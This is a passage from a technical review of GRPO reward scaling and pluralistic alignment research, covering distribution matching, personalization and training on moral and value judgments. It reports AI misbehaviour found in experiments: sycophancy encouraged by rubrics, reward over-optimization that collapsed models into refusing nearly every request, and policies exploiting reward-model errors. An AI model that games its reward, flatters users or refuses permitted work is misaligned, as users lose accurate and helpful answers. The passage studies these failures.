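An answer can therefore gain by lowering the rewards of the others. Larger groups bring the weight closer to zero but never make it positive. For any reward term that compares answers in pairs and treats both alike, such as a bonus for being different, GRPO keeps (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of the proper strength. This fraction is zero in groups of two, 1/3 in groups of four, and 3/7 in groups of eight, and it is always below 1/2.

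With the matching reward and no drift penalty, the policy in the 60/40 example settles at these probabilities of "report":

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred rewards | 100% | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Corrected weight of +1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Some designers may want to credit each answer only with its own reward, which means a weight of zero. A negative weight suits neither aim, but it does suit win rates within a group, because one answer's win is always another's loss and the purpose is to reward answers for beating the others.

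### The test on survey answers

The paper tests the prediction on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and the answers people gave in many countries. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a named country, using the matching reward and 256 answers per step for 200 steps. They then measured error on 510 new questions as the squared distance between the model's answers and the country's. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

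| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred rewards | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Standardized rewards | 0.508 | 0.207 | not run |
| Own reward only (weight of zero) | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Corrected (Team-GRPO) | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, centring made the model much worse than no training. At least 90% of its answers were the same on 97% of test items, compared with 17% before training. Standardization changed little, because in a pair it keeps only the sign of the reward difference, and the term that discourages repetition has already cancelled out of that difference.

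The researchers predicted the collapse before running the test, and their formulas closely matched how concentrated the other trained policies became. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on a poor choice of settings. The corrected model still put between 22% and 24% of its probability on the wrong options, down from 33%, although measuring with only 32 answers per question probably inflates all these figures.

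The same fault affects open-ended writing when the reward multiplies quality by difference from the other answers, as DARLING's does. In groups of two, centring then ranks the answers by quality alone, and a greater difference between them only makes the update larger. The researchers trained the model on real user prompts with such a reward and counted the distinct answers among ten samples. The untrained model gave 4.33, centring reduced this to 2.65, and the corrected method gave 4.56. When asked for a random prime below 50, the model trained with centring gave 23 in seven of ten answers. Its first answers scored higher for quality, at 9.04 against 8.51 for the corrected method, so a test of single answers would have favoured it.

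### Correcting the weight

Team-GRPO credits each answer with the difference it makes to the whole group:

Aₖ = R(group) − (G / (G − 1)) · R(group without answer k)

R is the total reward of a set of answers, recomputed as if that set were the whole group. The subtracted part doesn't depend on answer k, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the 60/40 example, groups of four get these advantages:

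| Group | Answer | Centred | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "report", one "don't" | "report" | −0.07 | −0.53 |
| | "don't report" | +0.20 | +1.60 |
| Two of each | "report" | +0.20 | +0.27 |
| | "don't report" | −0.20 | −0.27 |

"Report" is too common in the first group and too rare in the second, and both methods push in the right direction. But centring pushes twice as hard in the second group as in the first, measured by each group's total positive advantage. Team-GRPO pushes three times as hard in the first group as in the second.

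The correction takes almost no extra computation when the reward compares answers in pairs, because the program can reuse the comparisons it has already made. If a judge scores the group as a whole, the correction takes G more calls per group. In groups of two, removing an answer leaves nothing to compare, so the program estimates the missing part from the other answer and the rest of the batch. The correction also makes individual updates noisier. In one exact calculation, their variance was about five times that of leave-one-out in groups of three, and 1.1 to 2.1 times in the larger groups tested.

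For a simple matching reward, a team can instead keep centring and multiply the repetition term by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 in groups of four. No multiplier works in groups of two. If the reward multiplies quality by difference, no multiplier works at any group size.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) had already arrived at a similar correction in *Sample What You Say* while working on a different problem, which is that models often state a distribution correctly but can't sample from it. When told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned heads a probability of 68%.

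Scoring the whole group for how well it matches the target gives every answer the same reward, which centring removes. Arabi and colleagues therefore reward each answer separately:

r = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

This doubles the repetition term of the earlier matching reward and gives the right gradient until GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which adds a small push towards fewer distinct answers, in proportion to 1/G. The policy in the 60/40 example would settle at 65% in groups of four, 61.7% in groups of eight and 60.2% in the groups of 64 that they used. In groups of two, the result is the same as with plain centring. The GlobalOpinionQA test confirmed this pattern, with errors of 0.096 in groups of four and 0.073 in groups of eight.

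The method does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation, because the size of the reward shows how far the policy is from the target. Keeping only the sign of the reward worked for common outcomes but failed for rare ones. In groups of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.1% keeps getting a positive average advantage until the policy produces it about 1.1% of the time, so a view that one person in a thousand holds would appear about eleven times as often as it should.

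Training on opinion questions and on draws from an urn, with the target percentages in the prompt, reduced the error on new prompts by 80% to 92%, not counting the error that even a perfect sampler would show. When the prompt left out the percentages and the model had to infer them, for instance from the respondent's country, the error fell by 56% to 69%. Training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.1 points.

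If the pool's percentages are known and the model answers with a single letter, ordinary supervised training can fit the model's probabilities to them directly, without reinforcement learning. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of 1,506 American survey questions. On questions outside the training set, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Side effects were hard to predict, and a model Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

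In experiments by Arabi and colleagues, supervised training fitted the training distributions more closely than their method but lost 10 points on MMLU and 23 on a test of following instructions. They note that the supervised run had no drift penalty and a learning rate five times as high, so supervised training itself may not have caused the losses.

### Fitting answers to groups of users

A model that knows something about the person asking may not have to choose between the majority and the minority. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change how GRPO handles rewards from different kinds of users. Every training prompt includes a user's profile or belongs to a cluster of similar users. For each cluster p, the program keeps a running mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ of all past rewards, and the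 advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μₚ) / (σₚ + ε)

If past answers for a cluster were right 70% of the time, σₚ is 0.46. Four right answers to one prompt then each get an advantage of +0.65, whereas ordinary GRPO would give them an advantage of zero because their rewards are equal.

Wang, Peters and colleagues tested the method on film choices. They grouped about 6,000 users into ten clusters by age, sex and occupation, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the film each user watched next from four options:

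| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Standardizing by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Learned user variables (VPL) | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Another comparison in the paper shows a smaller lead over GRPO, 65.8% to 63.8%. In tests on writing reviews and describing music, the new method's gains on measures of similarity to a reference text were mostly small, but a judge model preferred its texts in every cluster.

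Each group in ordinary GRPO contains answers for only one user profile, so GRPO does not compare one user's rewards with another's. This counts against the researchers' claim that GRPO favours common preferences because it treats all rewards in a group as interchangeable. In their example, clusters with success rates of 10%, 50% and 90% get advantages with average sizes of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6 under GRPO, and dividing by each cluster's historical standard deviation gives the same sizes. More likely, the gain arises because a cluster's past average is a better guide to what the model should achieve for that user than one average for everybody. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the gain, which fits this explanation.

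The method therefore requires meaningful labels during training and assumes that preferences stay stable. It still maximizes the average reward, so if a cluster splits 60 to 40 on a question and the profile doesn't help predict who is on which side, the model learns the majority answer for that cluster.

Labels based on age or politics may be too crude for questions of value. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Its method uses no such labels and instead trains a small set of weighted reward models, so that the share of weight on models that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, models with 60% of the total weight would score the more popular answer higher.

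Each reward model then trains its own policy. An application can show answers from several policies, let the user choose one, or pick one at random according to the weights. The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the required accuracy, not the number of people. In their tests, the sets matched people's preferences better than any single reward model could. The method can't identify the actual groups in a population, because many different mixtures of people could produce the same percentages.

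### Majority winners and compromises

A single reward model trained with the usual loss ranks answers by their Borda score, so it doesn't necessarily favour the majority's first choice. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain this ranking in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of links between model training and voting theory. The ranking matches the Borda scores exactly if the comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score.

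Suppose 60% of readers rank three condolence letters as short, medium, long, and 40% rank them as medium, long, short. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the Borda scores are:

- **Short:** 60% prefer it to each of the others, so it scores 0.60.
- **Medium:** 40% prefer it to the short letter and everyone prefers it to the long one, so it scores 0.70.
- **Long:** 40% prefer it to the short letter and nobody prefers it to the medium one, so it scores 0.20.

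The reward model ranks the medium letter first, although 60% of readers prefer the short one. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training the reward model. The ranking then depends on how many pairwise comparisons each answer wins, and the short letter ranks first.

The case for the medium letter is that nobody ranks it last. Critics usually object that such scores favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The winner also depends on which alternatives people saw. If the long letter is left out of the comparisons, the short one scores 0.60 and the medium one 0.40. A GRPO run that compares the policy's own answers has the same problem, because the long letters soon disappear from its groups and the short letter then wins.

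### Choosing what the model should learn

In the 60/40 example, the policies differ in how often a user gets the answer that he or she agrees with. The last row assumes that the model guesses each user's view correctly 80% of the time:

| Policy | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Sampling from the pool's split | 60% | 40% | 52% |
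| Fitted to the user | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The majority answer makes sense when a single decision has to serve everyone, such as the default wording of a public notice. It also makes sense when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, since the majority is then more likely to be right than a randomly chosen rater. However, it disadvantages only the minority, and the same people may be outvoted on many questions.

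Sampling from the split in views suits tasks that need the whole distribution. Jo's example is forecasting how Californians will vote on a ballot measure. Another is simulating survey respondents, who have to disagree as real ones do. Sampling also keeps stories and recommendations varied. It is a poor way to give advice, because the model would tell some employees to report the theft and tell others who asked the same question not to.

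When someone asks for advice, the model can also convey the disagreement by stating what percentage of people hold each view, or by explaining several views in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to explain several views, using a version of GRPO that rewards an answer for covering different perspectives without repeating itself. Small models trained this way gave better multi-perspective answers than much larger models without this training. Such an answer doesn't show how many people hold each view, so a rare opinion may look as common as a popular one.

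Tailoring the answer to the user works well for style and entertainment, where one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. In the example, it beats the majority answer only if the model guesses the user's view correctly more than 60% of the time. On moral and political questions, even a correct guess has a risk, because people would mostly hear what they already believe. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their set of reward models small partly for this reason. Wang, Peters and colleagues warn that personalization could also help people spread targeted misinformation. They recommend letting users see which group the system has put them in, change it, or opt out. They also suggest giving everyone the same answers on factual and safety-critical matters.

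## What happened when models were trained on moral and value judgments

Researchers have used group-relative training to teach models moral frameworks, moral argument, particular cultural values and less biased language. The experiments described here changed the reward, the data or the whole training algorithm. None changed only the advantage formula, for example by training the same model on the same rewards with and without dividing by the standard deviation. The experiments are therefore better evidence about rewards and data than about how to scale advantages, although GRPO's arithmetic helps explain a few of the results.

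### Matching a verdict without sharing the reasons

Suppose a model must decide whether an employee should report a colleague's petty theft, and it receives a reward of 1 for giving the verdict that most readers gave. One answer recommends reporting because theft harms the owner, another because the contract requires it, and a third because that option came first in the list. A fourth recommends silence. GRPO gives the first three answers an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces all three lines of reasoning equally. A high score on such labels shows that the model gives the usual verdict, but its reasons may be ones that no reader would accept. Those reasons affect the verdict in cases where they support different answers, such as when the theft harms nobody but still breaks the contract.

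In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to teach models the frameworks behind moral verdicts. They started with 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every scenario as a utilitarian (produce the most good), as a deontologist (meet one's obligations) and as a virtue ethicist (act as a good person would), and its choices became the labels. In one scenario, a police officer faces an armed man who is threatening to kill his victim, and Claude chose to shoot under all three frameworks. In another, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again, and Claude chose to kill him only when reasoning as a utilitarian. Scenarios like the first cannot show which framework a model uses, so An and Du kept only the 171 on which the frameworks disagreed. They trained on 119 of these and tested on 50.

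An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for each framework, with four answers per prompt and up to 150 steps. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the framework's action, −1 for the other action and −3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the framework, up to 2 points. They chose this limit so that an answer with the wrong action and the full keyword bonus (1 point) would score below one with the right action and no keywords (3 points).

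This safeguard works only when the four answers choose different actions. If they all choose the same one, the update depends only on the keywords. Answers with 2, 3, 3 and 4 keywords would then have standardized advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. An and Du do not state whether they divided by the standard deviation, and they did not train a model without the keyword reward.

The test prompt mentioned no framework. The scores for the three frameworks sum to 1:

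| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

These scores exaggerate the differences in how often the model chose each framework's action. An and Du converted those rates to scores with a softmax, which divides the rates by a constant and exponentiates them. Because the rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points, the gap between scores of 0.964 and 0.014 implies a constant of at most 0.24. The deontological model therefore agreed with its own framework at most 21 percentage points more often than with utilitarianism. An and Du also used the 50 test scenarios to pick the best checkpoint for each framework. The deontological score peaked at step 75 and then declined, so part of that peak may be luck.

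The utilitarian result could also come from a model that had only learned to choose the second option. Across the scenarios An and Du analysed, the utilitarian label was the second action in 41.3% of cases, compared with 25.1% for deontology and 28.2% for virtue ethics. If these shares hold for all 680 scenarios, the utilitarian label was the second action about 64 points more often than the deontological one where the frameworks disagreed, so such a model would look strongly utilitarian. Swapping the order of the options would test this, but An and Du report no such test.

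Training on virtue ethics never raised the score above its starting value. An and Du suggest that there was little to gain because the base model already preferred virtue ethics. Ties in the decision reward may have contributed, since a policy that already chooses the labelled action usually produces groups in which only the keywords differ. But ties would leave the choices roughly unchanged, so they would not by themselves explain why the virtue score fell. The rewards fluctuated widely in all three runs, which An and Du attribute to sampling at a high temperature. With so few scenarios and one run per framework, chance could also explain much of the difference between frameworks.

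### Rewarding the quality of the argument

Rewarding the argument as well as the verdict might solve this problem, if better arguments lead to better judgments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this idea on Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. Their method works as follows:

1. A larger Gemma model extracts moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A logic solver keeps the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
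2. The policy writes eight arguments about a dilemma from an assigned framework, such as Kantian or care ethics. Five frameworks give 780 prompts, and the run uses each prompt twice.
3. The same model, with its current weights, compares every pair of arguments in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.
4. A program converts the verdicts into a strength score for each argument and subtracts a penalty for being longer than the group's average.
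5. The advantage is this reward minus the mean reward of the other seven arguments, without division by the standard deviation.

The design takes several precautions suited to a noisy judge. It compares responses in both orders, allows ties, and subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. No second run included the division, so we can't tell how much omitting it helped.

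The researchers checked the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. It gave the same verdict regardless of which argument came first on 66.5% of pairs, and 78.5% of those verdicts matched the preference of human raters. The match rate was 55% where the raters were nearly evenly split and 93% where they agreed most strongly. A judge with 31 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate, at 80.4%, but it reached a consistent verdict on 89.3% of pairs. This larger judge agreed with three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. That result does not validate the small judge that supplied the rewards, and no people rated the trained policy's arguments.

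Training made the model more decisive, but its moral judgment did not improve:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect answers to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

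The first row covers only ambiguous dilemmas. A separate judge confirmed the direction of the changes in indirectness and framing, but it rated 54% of the untrained model's answers as accepting the framing, compared with 5.2% in the table.

After training, the model also used "must" and "should" much more often in its arguments, and "because" and "though" less often. The reward favoured words of obligation more than any other feature the researchers measured. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to accept the premise in the prompt because it is the easiest one available. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the training data. Every dilemma presented its facts as given, so the model never had to challenge a false or slanted account.

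Examples in the prompt produced a similar pattern without any training. With four well-chosen examples, the untrained model changed its verdict in 2.1% of swapped pairs and sided with the narrator in 26.8% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0%. A model can therefore become both more decisive and more pliable without GRPO, so the advantage formula is unlikely to be the main cause.

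The main run trained only the model's visible answers, using dilemmas from novels, and two control runs each changed one part of this setup. One also trained the model's hidden reasoning, and the other used machine-written dilemmas. Both kept the improvement in consistency but sided with the narrator more often than the main run, by 3.7 and 4.6 points respectively. The machine-written dilemmas produced nearly the same style, so the novels were not its source. The researchers trained each version only once. They also never used a fixed judge, so it is unclear whether having the model judge its own work changed what it learned.

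One side effect, longer answers, does depend on comparison within the group. The average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty was relative to each answer's own group, so if all eight answers grew by 200 words, no answer's penalty increased. The judge's preference for longer arguments also offset nearly all of the penalty within each group. As a result, nothing brought the average back down when other rewarded features made the answers longer. A penalty that becomes steeper beyond a fixed word limit would discourage growth more strongly as answers get longer. The researchers add that GRPO's division by answer length may have encouraged the growth.

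The judge shared the policy's weights, so it also changed during training. On the human-written arguments, the share of pairs for which it gave no consistent verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. If the same happened on the policy's own arguments, more ties would have narrowed the spread of the rewards. Updates would then have become smaller with centring alone, but dividing by the spread would have restored them to full size.

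### Rubrics that reward agreement with the user

A rubric can directly encourage a model to be easily swayed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. Agreeing with a true claim or a reasonable preference doesn't count as sycophancy.

Researchers started from 3,602 values that earlier work had observed in real conversations with AI systems. An automated search picked 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The researchers then used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B with pairs of rubrics, one that emphasized a value and one that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those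 trained with the suppressing rubrics. They also scored 0.17 points higher on a 0-to-6 scale of agreeableness.

Each comparison varied the rubric, so the difference is evidence about the reward, not about GRPO's scaling. The effect is also small, given that the search deliberately targeted troublesome values. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. Centring the rewards cannot remove a judge's bias toward flattery or long answers.

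Human ratings contained a weaker version of the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. For moral claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The raters, questions and instructions all differed between the datasets, so any of them could explain the different gaps.

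### Values that the sampled answers never express

A more basic obstacle to learning diverse values is that people can choose only among the replies they are shown. Someone who wants religious comfort after a death cannot express that preference if all four replies are secular. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), who built Community Alignment, found this problem when they compared the preferences of 15,000 people surveyed in five countries with the answers of 21 language models. The range of values in the models' English answers covered only 41% of the individual preferences.

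The researchers used two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression. They collected candidate answers to the same prompts in three ways. The first sampled each answer independently from one model, and the second did the same with 21 models. The third asked one model to write four answers at once, representing diverse values. GPT-4o then picked the candidate that best expressed a chosen value.

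They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to favour each value, first by imitating the chosen answers and then with GRPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers, and GPT-4o compared each one with a randomly selected candidate, in both orders. The program multiplied the resulting reward by ten, but this had almost no effect because it also standardized the rewards.

Some runs collapsed when models were trained towards survival or traditional values on the independently sampled candidates. These models tended to refuse requests, and some answered "no" to almost every statement. The researchers attribute this to over-optimization. GRPO searches for new answers that score well, whereas imitation and DPO adjust the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. The reward depended only on which answer better expressed a value, not on whether it was useful, so a bare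 "no" could win. Dividing by the group's standard deviation may have made matters worse by giving small reward differences as much weight as large ones, but the researchers did not train without it.

They prevented the collapses by setting the drift penalty separately for each model, value and dataset, at weights from 0.05 to 0.4. This complicates the comparison, because the runs with diverse candidates often had a weaker penalty and could move further from the starting model. In four cases, however, the model and the penalty were the same for both kinds of candidates from a single model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the original:

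| Model and value | Penalty weight | Independent candidates | Diverse candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, traditional | 0.1 | 51% | 83% |
| 70B, traditional | 0.05 | 62% | 79% |
| 70B, self-expression | 0.4 | 43% | 64% |
| 70B, secular-rational | 0.4 | 49% | 55% |

Diverse candidates gave better results in all four cases, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. They also helped when the researchers used imitation or DPO, which suggests that the data was the main cause. The effect of GRPO itself varied. With diverse candidates, it raised the 8B model's win rate on traditional values from 70% after imitation to 83%, but it lowered the 70B model's rate on self-expression from 70% to 64%.

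The win rates come from the same judge that supplied the rewards. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was 86% accurate on the traditional dimension and 78% accurate on the survival dimension. Its verdicts can show that a model moved towards a value, but a model that refuses everything might also win.

### Adding a reward for variety

Another way to broaden a model's answers is to reward variety during training. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combined this with training on different perspectives. The models first imitated 2,700 of their own reasoning examples, each considering a question from several people's points of view. GRPO then trained them on a weighted sum of two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for variety in wording and structure. The training data covered ambiguous questions about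 social groups, international opinion surveys and moral cases.

The researchers also trained with GRPO on correctness alone, which makes it possible to separate the steps. These are average accuracies over six tasks, three of which did not appear in training:

| Starting model | Imitation only | GRPO for correctness | GRPO for correctness and variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
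| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |

Ordinary GRPO produced most of the gain over imitation. The variety reward slightly lowered the Qwen model's average and raised the Llama model's by 1.3 points. On the moral cases, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 69.5% to 66.8% and left Llama's almost unchanged.

Wang, Fan and colleagues argue that the variety reward prevents ties in groups where all the answers are right or all are wrong. It does, but as with any extra reward that breaks ties under standardization, variety alone then determines the updates from those groups, whatever its weight. They also describe the variety reward as reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, but the standard theorem on reward shaping covers only bonuses that cancel out over a complete attempt. A lasting bonus for varied wording does not cancel, so the more varied of two correct answers always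 earns more.

The variety reward also does not measure the range of a model's opinions, because a model can use varied vocabulary while defending a single view. The accuracy figures do not measure that range either, because most of the tasks have one accepted answer, and the survey questions have one for each country or role.

### Keeping or removing disagreement between raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared averaging ratings, taking a majority vote and keeping every rating as ways to handle disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities on five-point scales. Raters disagreed about the same answer in 85% of cases.

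For this comparison the researchers used DPO, so the results do not test group-relative advantages. They trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1:

| Treatment of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
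| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Averaging worked better than majority voting, which supports their conclusion because both methods leave one label per answer. Keeping every rating provided about three times as many labels but added little to the result. Requiring full agreement discarded about 85% of the answers, so its poor result may be due to a shortage of data.

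The models' behavior also depended on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Lower toxicity does not mean that a model represents its raters better, because it can become less toxic on average while moving further from what some of them wanted.

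A final experiment compared DPO with standardized GRPO on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. But DPO learns from answers that people have already rated, whereas GRPO samples new answers that must then be scored. Ali and colleagues do not explain in their description of the method how the new answers were scored. The gap could come from those scores, from the training settings or from GRPO itself. Testing the effect of dividing by the standard deviation would have required another GRPO run that only centred the rewards.

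Reddy, Yang and Zhai favour GRPO for a similar problem. In *BiasGRPO*, they describe social bias as a subjective reward with high variance and no single correct answer. They report that replacing PPO's value model with a group baseline made training more stable, and that sampling new answers allows exploration that DPO lacks. Their argument concerns the source of the baseline, and centring alone would provide the same baseline.

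Some teams split a value judgment into several scores. Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, combine multiple rewards to reduce discrimination in Chinese contexts. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) uses a learned model to score answers to 7,000 hostile prompts for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. It warns that a policy could exploit consistent errors in that model, or sacrifice one quality for another if the weights are wrong. Changing how GRPO scales the total score would not correct either problem, because a polite but useless refusal that scored higher than a helpful answer would still rank above it.
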